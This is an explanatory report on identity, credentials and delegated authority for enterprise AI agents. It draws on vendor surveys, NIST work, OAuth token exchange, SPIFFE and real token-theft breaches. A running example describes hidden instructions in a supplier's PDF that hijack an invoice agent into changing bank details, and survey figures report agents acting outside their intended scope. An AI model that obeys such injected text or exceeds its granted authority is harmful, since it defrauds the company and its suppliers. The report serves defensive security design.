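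According to the same paper, unequal chances of being found do not bias the estimate if they affect only one of two independent lists. This suggests pairing an automated search with a thorough manual check of randomly chosen teams, because random selection does not favour agents that are easy to find. The estimate still leaves out agents that no method can detect, such as one on an employee's home computer that uses the employee's password.

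Lists can also overlap because one helped to produce the other, for example if analysts check the network traffic of every application on the OAuth list. This positive dependence also makes the estimate too low. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) reports that researchers often see it in studies of disease and population.

Other errors push the estimate up. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021) also covers negative dependence, where being on one list makes a unit less likely to be on the other. An OAuth search and a laptop search might behave this way, since the first mostly finds agents on vendors' servers and the second finds local ones. Poor matching also raises the estimate, from 200 to 300 if analysts fail to recognise 20 of the 60 shared agents because the names differ.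 The method also assumes that the population does not change between searches, which is doubtful for agents that exist only for one task. If the matching is good and both methods favour the same easy cases, 200 is a reasonable minimum, but it would be a mistake to report it as the total number of agents.

### What the surveys measured

Companies rarely publish such estimates, and the best-known figures on agent visibility come from surveys sponsored by vendors that sell products to improve it. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey that Baron describes and helped write its questions. The Cloud Security Alliance ran it online in January 2026 and received 228 responses from IT and security professionals. According to its summary, 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish human activity from that of agents. The detailed results support a weaker claim, because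 32% said they could distinguish the two "very clearly" and the 68% are all the others, including any who could do it fairly well. Some of the 68% may have had no agents to distinguish, since 18% of respondents reported not using any.

In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to their context or initiator. This seems to contradict the 68%, but 44% agreed only "somewhat". In the Strata survey, which used a stricter question, 28% could reliably trace actions in all environments and 46% only in some. The combined 74% is close to Baron's 69%. Most respondents can apparently trace agents to some extent, but far fewer can do so in every environment.

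In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) collected 418 responses from IT and security professionals for a survey sponsored by Token Security. As with the previous survey, the sponsor paid for the work and helped write the questionnaire. While 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into agents (a different measure from the earlier 68%), 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% had done so several times. If everyone answered both questions, at least half of the respondents were highly confident and had also discovered unknown agents, because 68% and 82% add up to 150%.

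Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) explains the overlap by distinguishing between having enough visibility for daily operations and being sure that every agent is known. In a webinar summarised in Token Security's *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026), the company's chief executive similarly said that security leaders first say they have visibility, thinking of approved deployments, but become less sure when the conversation turns to local coding agents and automations that employees have made.

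Both explanations are plausible, but the 82% is not simply a measure of failure. A company that searches thoroughly will discover more unknown agents than one that never looks, so some of these respondents may have good visibility because of what they found. The headline of the survey's press release says that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents in their environments", but the question was about agents that companies had already discovered. *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (Simko, 2026) gives the question's wording as an "AI agent or autonomous workflow", which is also broader than the headline.

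The highest figure comes from the *2026 CISO AI Risk Report* (2026) by Saviynt, which sells identity software. For the report, Cybersecurity Insiders surveyed 235 security and IT leaders at American and British companies with at least 5,000 employees. It found that 92% lacked full visibility into their "AI identities", a term that includes copilots and applications built on language models as well as agents. A company that had missed one chatbot would not have full visibility.

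Saviynt's report states that 86% of respondents "lack or don't enforce" access policies for AI identities. This total can mislead because it includes 36% with partial policies and 8% who didn't know. Only 10% had no policy and no current plan for one. The report's 6.4-point margin of error accounts for chance variation in sampling, but not for the possibility that people worried about AI were more likely to respond.

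The incident figures conflict more seriously. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* adds a survey that Enterprise Management Associates conducted for Cequence Security.

| Sponsor | Respondents | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token Security | 418 | A security incident involving an agent or autonomous workflow in the past year | 65% |
| Zenity | 445 | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
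| Saviynt | 235 | A security incident or contained near-miss in the past year | 33% |
| Cequence Security | 202 | An agent acting outside its intended scope | 65% |
| Cequence Security | 202 | Measurable impact on the organisation | 29% |

The figures vary partly because their definitions differ. Cequence's falls from 65% to 29% when only cases with measurable impact are included, and another 35.6% of its respondents had caught a near-miss before it did material harm. Token's figure is also 65%, but the match is a coincidence because one figure is for agents acting out of scope and the other is for security incidents.

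Definitions don't explain all the differences. Saviynt counted near-misses and still got a lower figure than Token or Zenity. Its respondents were senior people at large companies, who may hear of fewer incidents or may reserve the word for serious ones. The Token and Zenity surveys came from the same research body and had similar kinds of respondents, yet their figures differ by 18 points. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 7 points between random samples of that size. The inclusion of autonomous workflows and the few months between the surveys may explain some of the gap. No respondent to Token's survey reported an incident without material business impact. Minor incidents are common in security work, so respondents may have counted only the harmful ones. None of these percentages is a reliable estimate of how often agents cause incidents.

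The surveys are more consistent about unapproved AI. In addition to Token's 82%, 75% of Saviynt's respondents had found unsanctioned AI tools, and 54% of Zenity's reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a 2025 global study in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's rules, although that covers any use of AI, not only agents. Unregistered agents therefore appear to be common in companies like those surveyed, but the number in a typical company is unclear. Zenity's range of 1 to 100 is too wide to give a useful estimate. Its count of more than 150,000 items in Fortune 50 companies, which NHI Mgmt Group also cites, includes all resources tied to agents and automations, whether or not anyone had approved them.

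## Giving each agent an identity of its own

A registry may list the invoice agent as one program, but the finance system will still record its work under an integration account that two older programs also use. To have the agent's work recorded separately, the company has to give it credentials that nothing else uses. According to Enterprise Security Tech, the six agencies urge organisations to treat every agent as a distinct identity. Few companies seem to do so, although the main technology for it predates today's agents.

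### Shared keys and borrowed logins

An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request, and the receiving system accepts the request from anyone who has the key. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, explains that the key therefore doesn't prove identity. An API key usually gives broad access to a service, and people often leave it in configuration files or logs where others can read it.

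Sharing an account makes this worse. If someone copies the integration account's key, the company can't tell from the finance log which changes came from its own three programs and which from the thief. Replacing the key means updating all three programs at once, so staff may put it off. The key also has to permit everything any of the three programs needs to do. If one of the older programs deletes duplicate supplier records, the invoice agent can delete supplier records too.

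In the mail and document store, the agent borrows the clerk's access instead. NIST warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to show who took an action so that they can't plausibly deny it. The clerk might be blamed for something the agent did, or might commit fraud and blame the agent.

Two figures from 2026 suggest that these practices are common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as independent identities, crediting both figures to a report by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents. Gravitee's press release (2026) describes that report as a survey of 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents, but contains neither figure. The Nexus Guard, in *45.6% of AI Agents Share Credentials. Only 21.9% Have Their Own Identity*, credits the same percentages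 to another vendor, AGAT Software, and a survey of more than 900 executives and practitioners. Both accounts also report that 24.4% of organisations have full visibility into communication between agents, so they almost certainly draw on the same survey, though its sample remains uncertain.

The question also differs between sources. In The Nexus Guard, the 45.6% are technical teams that use shared keys when agents authenticate to one another. Such a team could still give each agent its own account in the finance system. Otsuka and colleagues treat the two percentages as parts of one total, with borrowed human credentials making up the rest, which would be wrong if the percentages answer different questions.

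*69% Of Enterprises Deploy AI Agents With Shared Credentials* (2026) similarly reports that 69% of companies have agents that share credentials and 32% give each agent its own limited identity. The figures appear to come from VentureBeat's *The agent security gap*, a survey of 107 organisations in June 2026. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 9 points. In the Strata-sponsored survey, the Cloud Security Alliance found that the most common ways for agents to sign in were static API keys, passwords and shared service accounts. Roughly a fifth to a third of the organisations in these surveys give agents separate identities, but the sources are too weak to support a narrower range.

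### Four meanings of identity

A company that wants to identify its agents has to decide what it is identifying. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four types of non-human identity and warn that confusing them leads to solutions that don't fit the problem.

| Identity | What it refers to | For the invoice agent | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained model, including its weights, design and training history | The LLM its vendor uses, perhaps for many other products | The developer retrains the model or the vendor switches to another |
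| Configured agent | The instructions, persona and tools that shape one deployment | Instructions for handling invoices and access to four systems | Someone edits the instructions or adds a tool |
| Running workload | One process on one machine | The copy handling Tuesday's email | A new copy starts |
| Delegated authority | What a person or organisation has authorised | The clerk's permission to read mail and documents | The permission expires or the clerk withdraws it |

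An agent's model reveals little about the agent, because the same weights could also run a chatbot that writes poems. Developers often publish a model card describing a model's training and intended use, but the card does not prove that a particular server is running that model.

Most people who talk about "the invoice agent" mean the configured agent. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related vulnerabilities in the configured agent, because an attacker can inject instructions, steal credentials or misuse tools without altering the model. Delegated authority is different in kind from the other three. Any of them can carry it, usually as a token linked to the person who gave permission. The running workload is the easiest to identify reliably, and engineers already have mature tools for it.

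### Certificates for running programs

A program that proves its identity with a password has to keep the password somewhere, and anyone who finds it can impersonate the program. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) avoids this by having the infrastructure confirm the program's identity. SPIFFE defines the names and credentials, and the SPIFFE Runtime Environment (SPIRE) is software that issues them. If the company ran the invoice agent on its own servers, the process would go roughly as follows.

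1. An administrator registers a name for the agent. The name combines a trust domain, meaning the organisation or environment that vouches for it, with a path such as finance/invoice-agent. The administrator also lists properties that the process must have, such as a particular user account and the fingerprint of its container image, the package that holds its software. Changing any file in the package changes the fingerprint.
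2. SPIRE checks the host. Each machine runs a small SPIRE program, which has to show a central server which machine it is on. In a cloud, it can present a document that the provider has signed. On the company's own hardware, a security chip can provide the proof.
3. The invoice agent starts and asks the local SPIRE program for an identity, without sending a password. The SPIRE program asks the operating system which process is calling and compares its properties with the registered ones. A rogue process on the same machine can't simply ask for the invoice agent's credential, because its properties don't match.
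4. If the check succeeds, the agent receives a short-lived certificate and a matching private key. (SPIRE can also issue a signed token.) When the agent connects to another service, each side presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching key. The private key never crosses the network, whereas an API key does so with every request.
5. Before the certificate expires, the local SPIRE program obtains a new one and passes it to the agent, which can keep working. If the administrator has deleted the registration, no new certificate arrives and the old one soon stops working.

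Short certificate lifetimes limit the damage from theft. Suppose certificates last 60 minutes and SPIRE replaces them after 30. A certificate in use is at most 30 minutes old, so a thief who copies it and its key at a random moment can use them for another 30 to 60 minutes, or 45 on average. An API key that the company replaces once a year would give the thief six months on average. Short lifetimes don't help if the thief stays on the machine and copies each new certificate and key as they arrive.

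NIST observes that many companies deploy short-lived agents without realising that their credentials should be equally short-lived. It also recommends Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which ties an access token to a private key. The agent signs each request with the key, so a copied token is useless without it. Otsuka and colleagues consider this especially valuable for agents, whose tokens tend to last longer and pass through more intermediaries than those of human sessions.

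If the finance system accepts only API keys, the agent can't use its certificate there directly. HashiCorp's Vault, a product that stores secrets, now accepts SPIFFE identities, so the agent could present its certificate to Vault and collect the finance key when needed. The company would still have to create a finance key for this agent alone, or the log would be no clearer than before.

Otsuka and colleagues cite Block, a payments company, as an early case of SPIFFE running in production together with OAuth and newer standards for workloads. Block's conference talk about it shows that the approach is workable, but not that it reduces incidents. The approach also assumes that the company using an agent controls the servers it runs on. If the invoice agent runs on its vendor's servers, the company can't check the host or the process directly. The vendor would have to run SPIRE or something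 similar, and the company would have to trust the vendor's checks.

### Accounts from creation to retirement

A certificate identifies a running process, but the agent also needs an account in each system it uses, and someone has to remove those accounts later. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) is a standard for creating, changing and deleting accounts across systems. Companies already use it for employees. When someone leaves, the identity provider can use SCIM to close that person's account in every connected application.

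The same messages could manage an agent's accounts. Once the company approves the invoice agent, the identity provider sends messages to create an account for it in the finance system, document store and chat, with an owner and a review date. If the owner moves to another job, one change at the identity provider updates all three accounts. When the company retires the agent, another message disables them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, recommends SCIM and single sign-on for managing agents centrally.

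SCIM's core records describe users and groups, so the connected systems would need a shared way to mark an account as an agent and record its owner. Systems that don't support SCIM would need manual work. Closing an account may also leave its API keys active. SCIM is also a poor fit for individual runs, since creating and deleting accounts in several systems for a one-minute task would be wasteful. A sensible division is to use SCIM for the configured agent and SPIFFE for each running copy, with a record linking the two.

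Otsuka and colleagues argue that blocking every agent without company credentials pushes employees towards unapproved channels, where nobody logs what the agents do, but they give no figures for how often this happens. NIST similarly says that for consumer agents, the "secure path" must also be the "easy path".

### What a valid certificate leaves open

Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content". Suppose the invoice agent has a certificate and its own accounts, and then reads the PDF with the hidden instruction to change other suppliers' bank details. Its process, container image and private key do not change, so the finance system still accepts the connection.

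Many agents call a model on another company's servers and load their instructions from a database. Neither the model nor the instructions are in the container image, so the image's fingerprint doesn't cover them, and either could change without affecting the certificate.

Researchers have proposed tying an agent's identity more closely to the model and code it runs. One design that Otsuka and colleagues describe adds a fingerprint of the model and its software version to the agent's identity record, so that changing either invalidates the identity. Another approach uses a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that can prove to an outside party that it is running specific, unmodified code. Both could reveal a swapped model, but they would not catch the hidden text in the PDF, because that attack arrives in the material the agent processes and leaves its code and model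 unchanged.

Otsuka and colleagues would therefore replace the yes-or-no credential with a confidence score, which falls when an agent's observed behaviour differs from what it declared. They offer this as a frame for future research and don't explain how to calculate the score. Much of the difficulty would be in judging behaviour, which a company has to do however good its agents' credentials are.

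Separate identities do have more modest benefits. The invoice agent would appear under its own name in the finance log, and the company could disable it without stopping the two older programs. The company could also remove the agent's access to anything that only those programs need.

### NIST's project

The most prominent public attempt to turn these pieces into practical guidance is a project from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed the project in February and invited comments until 2 April. It lists MCP, OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM among the candidate standards.

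The proposal covers agents inside an organisation, which has more control over them and the systems they use. Possible demonstrations include agents for office work, security analysis and software development. The proposal excludes external agents from untrusted sources, at least initially. It also excludes language models working alone and systems that only retrieve documents for a model to use.

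Booth and colleagues want to explore how to identify agents, authorise them, link them to the people they act for and log what they do. They also want to track where an agent's prompts and data came from. For the invoice agent, that would mean recording that the new account number came from an email.

Many of their questions concern problems that a certificate doesn't solve. They ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on its task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. They ask how to give an agent only the privileges it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. They also ask how to decide whether a user may see an answer that an agent assembled from several sources, since the combination may be more sensitive than any of its parts.

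The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk on 10 November. NIST used the comments in its August post, which focuses on familiar bad habits such as shared credentials, permanent keys and excessive access. NIST also warns there against asking people for approval so often that they click "allow" without thinking. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, and in October it published a second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

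The demonstration has not appeared yet, so companies that want a tested design to copy will have to wait. Galluzzo's notice still called it "planned", and in November the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, listed its status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for super intelligence, which has replaced "AI" in the project's name.) The NCCoE has published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis.

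### Adapting standards or starting again

NIST holds that existing identity standards are the foundation for agents, even if they need to evolve. Its argument is strongest for the problems it describes in the August post, because companies could use existing standards to stop sharing keys and issue short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found a similar consensus among respondents to a separate NIST request on agent security, who saw NIST's digital identity guidelines as the foundation but incomplete for agents.

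Otsuka and colleagues disagree. They argue that identity systems for people assume a lasting individual who cannot be copied, but anyone with an agent's files can run a hundred copies of it, and the same input may produce different actions. They add that OAuth assumes a person is present to give consent and that permission passes once, from the user to one program. They conclude that developers must design agent identity from first principles. Aegis Labs (2026) told NIST that agents are a third class of actor, distinct from people and service accounts, and need their own authorisation model.

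A commenter from Hushmesh raised a different objection under NIST's August post, arguing that an agent's identity is only as trustworthy as the organisation that runs it, including its staff, servers and keys. When agents from several organisations work together, the commenter said, each organisation inherits the others' weaknesses. Hushmesh and Aegis Labs both promote their own designs, but the point applies directly to an invoice agent on a vendor's servers. The other side has commercial interests too. Okta, which sells identity services, was among the companies that answered NIST's request.

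The evidence in *AI Identity* supports a narrower conclusion than the one the paper draws. The paper rates SPIFFE and the related workload standards as ready for production, and several of the partial remedies it describes, including DPoP, extend OAuth. The gap it treats as most fundamental is that no credential can prove an agent's intent, but it also asks whether cryptography could ever do so. If cryptography can't, a new foundation would have the same gap.

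According to South, existing OAuth standards work well when an agent operates within one organisation's systems while the user is present. They may fall short when the agent crosses organisations, works long after the user has left or serves several people with different permissions. On this view, a company can give its in-house agents proper identities now, but agents that move between companies still pose unsolved problems.

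Standards bodies are working on those problems but have not yet settled on one approach. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two independent proposals for authorising agents, both called AAuth. One would extend OAuth, and the other is an input to work at the OpenID Foundation. A third effort, the AI Identity Management System, combines existing standards and is now with a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

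Otsuka and colleagues found that the products vendors are selling have incompatible credential formats, sources of trust and delegation rules. South warns that proprietary identity systems would force developers to build many one-off integrations and leave companies with several security models. The invoice agent could have a well-protected identity in each of its four systems but no name common to all of them.

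## Passing authority from a person to an agent and onward

Delegation means giving an agent authority to act for a person or another agent, with both parties on record. For example, the invoice agent can change a supplier's bank details because an accounts clerk has the right to change them. The agent's separate identity lets the finance log show its name, but the finance system also needs a way to identify whose authority the agent is using.

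### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways of acting for someone. Under impersonation, the invoice agent presents a token that lists only the clerk, and the finance system treats the agent as the clerk. The token can still have tight limits, such as a short lifetime or a single use, but neither the finance system nor anyone who reads its log can tell the agent from the clerk.

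Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity. The token names both the clerk, whose rights are being used, and the agent using them. The finance system can then apply rules that depend on both, which it could not do under impersonation. For example, it can let the clerk change bank details directly but require a colleague's approval when the clerk works through an agent.

South recommends replacing impersonation with delegation, but Jones and colleagues treat both as legitimate. Impersonation has the advantage of working with systems that recognise only users, so a company with an old finance system may have no other choice.

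### Exchanging the clerk's token

A token exchange is a request to trade one token for another. Suppose the company runs the invoice agent on its own servers, the agent can prove its identity with a workload certificate, and the finance system accepts tokens from the company's identity provider. The exchange could go as follows.

1. The clerk signs in and assigns the task. The identity provider issues a token that represents the clerk. It can include an entry called "may_act", which lists the invoice agent as a party allowed to act for the clerk.
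2. The agent sends this token to the identity provider as the subject token. It adds an actor token, which proves its own identity, and states which system it wants to call and what it wants to do there.
3. The identity provider validates both tokens and checks the request against company policy. It can refuse, or grant less than the agent requested, in which case it has to tell the agent what it granted.
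4. The identity provider returns a new token, which the agent presents to the finance system.

If the agent leaves out the actor token, the result is impersonation rather than delegation. Jones and colleagues warn against accepting exchange requests from programs that haven't identified themselves, because anyone with a stolen token could then trade it for others.

The new token might contain the following entries. The names are invented.

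```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "accounts-clerk",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "aud": "finance-system",
  "scope": "supplier.read bank-details.update",
  "exp": 1796119500
}
```

The issuer ("iss") is the identity provider, which signs the token so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. The subject ("sub") is the clerk, and the actor ("act") is the agent. The audience ("aud") is the system that should accept the token, so the document store would reject this one. The scope lists what the agent may do. The expiry time ("exp"), given in seconds since the start of 1970, is 10:05 UTC on 1 December 2026. If the identity provider issued the token at 10:00, the agent has five minutes to use it.

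With this token, the finance log can record that the invoice agent changed the bank details on the clerk's authority. Under the shared integration account, the log could not show which agent made the change or who authorized it.

The procedure is awkward when supplier emails arrive at night, because the clerk is away and the agent can't start an exchange without a valid token for the clerk. Jones and colleagues allow the identity provider to issue a refresh token for such cases, a longer-lived credential that a program uses to obtain new access tokens, although they don't expect most exchanges to produce one. A refresh token keeps the agent working, but a thief who steals it can use it for longer than a stolen access token.

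### A second exchange for a sub-agent

The invoice agent might start a sub-agent, the contract checker, to compare the supplier's record with the contract. The contract checker needs to read the record in the finance system but not change it. It gives the invoice agent a short-lived token that proves the checker's identity. The invoice agent sends this token to the identity provider as the actor token, with its own delegated token as the subject token, and asks for read access only.

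```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "accounts-clerk",
  "act": {
    "sub": "contract-checker",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
  },
  "aud": "finance-system",
  "scope": "supplier.read",
  "exp": 1796119380
}
```

The subject of the new token is still the clerk. The outer actor is the contract checker, which is using the token now, and the nested actor is the invoice agent, which passed on the work. The new token omits the first token's permission to update bank details and expires two minutes earlier.

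Jones and colleagues give an example in which a service exchanges a token it received from another service. An exchange does not normally cancel the original token, so a contract checker that worked this way would hold both tokens, including the one that can change bank details. The invoice agent avoids this by making the exchange itself and passing on only the narrower token. Tying the original token to the invoice agent's private key would also stop the contract checker from using it.

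### Narrowing at each hop

Each hop should be able to remove permissions but never add any. If S₀ is the set of things the clerk may do, S₁ what the invoice agent may do for the clerk, and S₂ what the contract checker may do, the rule for a chain of n hops is

S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Sₙ

where ⊇ means "contains everything in". In the example, the clerk may read supplier records, change bank details and approve payments. The agent receives the first two permissions and the contract checker only the first. Expiry times should follow the same pattern, with no token outlasting the one it came from.

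An identity provider can enforce the rule by calculating each new set as an overlap:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∩ Aₖ₊₁ ∩ Rₖ₊₁

Here A is the most the company allows the next agent to do, and R is what that agent has requested. The overlap can't contain anything missing from Sₖ, so even if an attacker hijacks the contract checker and has it request permission to approve payments, the calculation leaves that permission out.

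Token exchange does not guarantee that an identity provider will narrow an agent's permissions. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting the scope and lifetime of tokens to reduce abuse, but leave the policy to each organisation. South's list of unsolved problems includes chains of agents with no clear way to narrow permissions.

An agent can also get more access than it needs by requesting several permissions at several systems at once. Jones and colleagues explain that such a request covers every combination of permission and system. Suppose the invoice agent needs a different permission in each of its four systems, and each system recognises all four permission names. A single token would grant 4 × 4 = 16 permissions, 12 of them unnecessary, while a separate token for each system would grant only the four it needs.

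### Where the chain fails

Receiving systems are not supposed to base access decisions on the nested record of earlier actors. Jones and colleagues call those entries "informational only" and require systems to decide using the token's main entries and the current actor. Suppose the company has banned an experimental agent from anything involving payments. That agent could pass a request to the invoice agent, and a finance system that follows the standard would have to disregard the experimental agent's involvement. The identity provider would have to enforce the ban when the agents exchange tokens. Some systems may ignore the actor entry altogether, which turns delegation back into impersonation.

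The record of the delegation chain may be lost over several token exchanges. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the token exchange standard has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating the chain from one exchange to the next. The paper proposes six profiles, some of which disclose the whole chain and others only part of it. A company may have good reason to hide part of the chain, since an outside system doesn't need a list of its internal agents. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that may never become a standard.

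Scopes are often too coarse for the task. In the sample token, "bank-details.update" covers every supplier in the finance system. If hidden text in a PDF causes the agent to change the account numbers of a whole group of suppliers, the token is valid for each change. The maker of the finance system decides which scopes exist, so a customer can't limit permission to one change for one supplier unless the system supports it. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows such limits, but both the identity provider and the finance system have to support it.

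Finer scopes also have to be granted at the right time. South notes that granting permissions in advance conflicts with giving a flexible agent only what it needs. The invoice agent could start with read access and request permission to change one supplier's record after reading the email. But by then the email may have hijacked the agent, and the hijacked agent would choose which supplier's record to request.

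Delegation chains that cross company boundaries are the hardest to control. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds that existing specifications provide useful parts but no consistent way to represent delegated actors across the types of token that organisations exchange. This is also an Internet-Draft, and the April version was set to expire on 1 November 2026.

When a company creates a role in its cloud account that trusts a supplier's whole account, it can verify that a request comes from that account, but not that the supplier meant to send it. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes an attacker who exploited this between 14 and 26 October 2026, using credentials from an Amazon cloud account associated with Qubole. Qubole's customers had created such roles in their own accounts, and the attacker used them to enter several of those accounts,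 read stored data and collect more credentials. The investigators work for Wiz, which sells cloud security.

### MCP and cross-application grants

MCP began without any authentication, according to South, and its developers later settled on OAuth 2.1, a stricter version of OAuth. A server that follows the June 2025 MCP specification accepts only tokens issued for that server and must not forward them to other systems. For example, a finance system's MCP server must reject a token issued for the chat system's MCP server. Authorisation is optional in MCP, though, so a server can support the protocol without checking tokens.

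These rules cover the connection between the agent and the MCP server. The server often has to call another system, and South reported in October 2025 that MCP had not fully standardised how the server should identify itself to that system. Developers mostly wrote their own solutions. Token exchange, in which the server trades the agent's token for one that the next system accepts, could fill the gap. If the server instead uses a single powerful account for everyone, the record stops identifying the clerk and the agent at that point.

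MCP relied on dynamic client registration, which let any program register with a server and obtain credentials. This made connections easy but, as South explains, produced large numbers of anonymous clients. The November 2025 version of the specification prefers a different method, in which a developer publishes the client's details at a web address that also serves as the client's identifier. The address shows who controls those details but not whether the client is safe.

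Ordinary OAuth also lets employees connect applications to one another through consent screens, and the security team may have no say. Cross-application grants move the decision to the identity provider. The application running the agent already has proof that the clerk has signed in. It sends this proof to the identity provider in a token exchange and specifies the target application. The identity provider checks the company's policy and returns a short-lived signed grant. The agent's application sends the grant to the document store's authorisation service, which issues an access token.

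The clerk sees no consent screen, which may reduce the habit of clicking "allow" without reading, and the security team can list or block such connections in one place. The formal name is the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, often called Cross App Access. MCP added it as an optional extension in November 2025, when the grant was still a working-group draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force.

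Both applications have to support the grant and trust the same identity provider, so the grant suits software that one company uses internally. It wouldn't help the invoice agent use a supplier's portal, because the supplier has no reason to trust the company's identity provider. It also leaves the receiving application's scopes as coarse as they were.

### The confused deputy

A token can be valid at every hop and still let someone use powers they should not have. In 1988, Norm Hardy described the classic case, a compiler he called a confused deputy. The compiler, a program that turns source code into working software, had permission to write to a system folder so it could record usage statistics. The folder also contained the computer's billing file. A user who had no access to the billing file told the compiler to save its debugging output to that file, and the compiler overwrote the billing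 records.

An agent can easily end up in the compiler's position. Suppose the invoice agent takes requests in the team's chat and uses its own powerful account in the finance system. A salesperson with no access to the finance system asks the agent to change a supplier's bank details. The system checks the agent's rights, finds them sufficient and makes the change.

Token exchange can prevent this if the agent has to request a token with the salesperson as the subject. Since the salesperson's set S₀ doesn't include changing bank details, no later set in the chain can include it either. The ordinary code around the model should choose whose token to use, because a persuasive message might lead the model to choose the clerk's.

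The supplier's email is a harder case because the supplier never requests a token. The clerk assigned the agent to handle invoices and has the right to change bank details, so the token correctly names the clerk as its subject, and each set of permissions is a subset of the previous one. The attacker has changed only what the agent does with the clerk's authority, and the delegation record doesn't show that the email prompted the action.

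### The Salesloft Drift breach

An attacker who steals a valid token can use the access it grants without tricking anyone. In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to take data from many companies at once. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chatbot for corporate websites from the sales software company Salesloft. The companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records.

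Salesloft confirmed that the attackers had been in its development platform between March and June 2025, according to a law firm's summary, McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. The attackers stole the tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce, Google Workspace and other applications. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google's security researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), dates the theft of Salesforce data from 8 August to at least 18 August.

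The tokens gave access to customers' accounts, sales opportunities, user lists and support cases. One query that Larsen and colleagues published requested up to 10,000 support cases. The attackers then searched the data for Amazon cloud keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues believe the attackers' main purpose was to harvest these credentials. Rules that narrow what a token can access do not restrict a password pasted into a support ticket.

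On 28 August Google announced that the attackers had also used Drift tokens on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Google analyst Austin Larsen told CyberScoop that the company knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to Enterprise Security Tech. Tyler McLellan, another Google analyst, said that a single token stolen from Salesloft had let the attackers reach the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. One supplier held the grants of all these customers, although each had granted access only to its own data.

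It is unclear from the companies' accounts who noticed the problem first. On 20 August Salesloft announced that it had detected a security issue in Drift that day. It asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, according to Krebs on Security (2025), did not say that tokens had already been stolen. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens the same day, 12 days after the data theft began. Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, learned of the issue on 23 August, disconnected Drift and started an investigation. Google published its account on 26 August.

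The attackers deleted their query jobs but not the logs, so customers still had evidence. Google advised companies to look for unusual activity by the account that Drift used in Salesforce. The token identified the thief as Drift, so investigators had to rely on other details, such as connections through the anonymity network Tor and a program using the name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". A token that listed the subject and actor separately would not have exposed the thief either, because it would still have listed Drift as the actor.

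The attackers also tried to use Drift tokens at Okta, but failed. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* credits the company's own controls. Okta sells identity products and so benefits from this explanation, but that doesn't necessarily make it wrong. A customer can, for instance, accept a supplier's token only from the supplier's network addresses. Okta also reports that attackers compromised another application, Gainsight, from late October 2025 and used its tokens to enter the Salesforce accounts of an undisclosed number of companies.

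### Supplier breaches in autumn 2026

A year later, attackers were looking for stored credentials at companies that host software for AI developers. In another Wiz article, *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) count at least nine such platforms that disclosed incidents in October 2026, and they added three more in early November. Public reports describe attackers hunting for environment variables, especially those that grant access to AI models. These variables are settings a program reads when it starts, and developers often store API keys in them.

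Northflank (2026) disclosed its breach on 30 October. An outside company, Wiz, alerted Northflank at 11:43 UTC, and Northflank's engineers started reviewing the alert a minute later. At 13:40 Northflank told customers to replace their environment variables, and at 13:58 it told them to assume that the attackers had decrypted all of those variables. By 15:12 several customers had confirmed that someone had used their AI keys.

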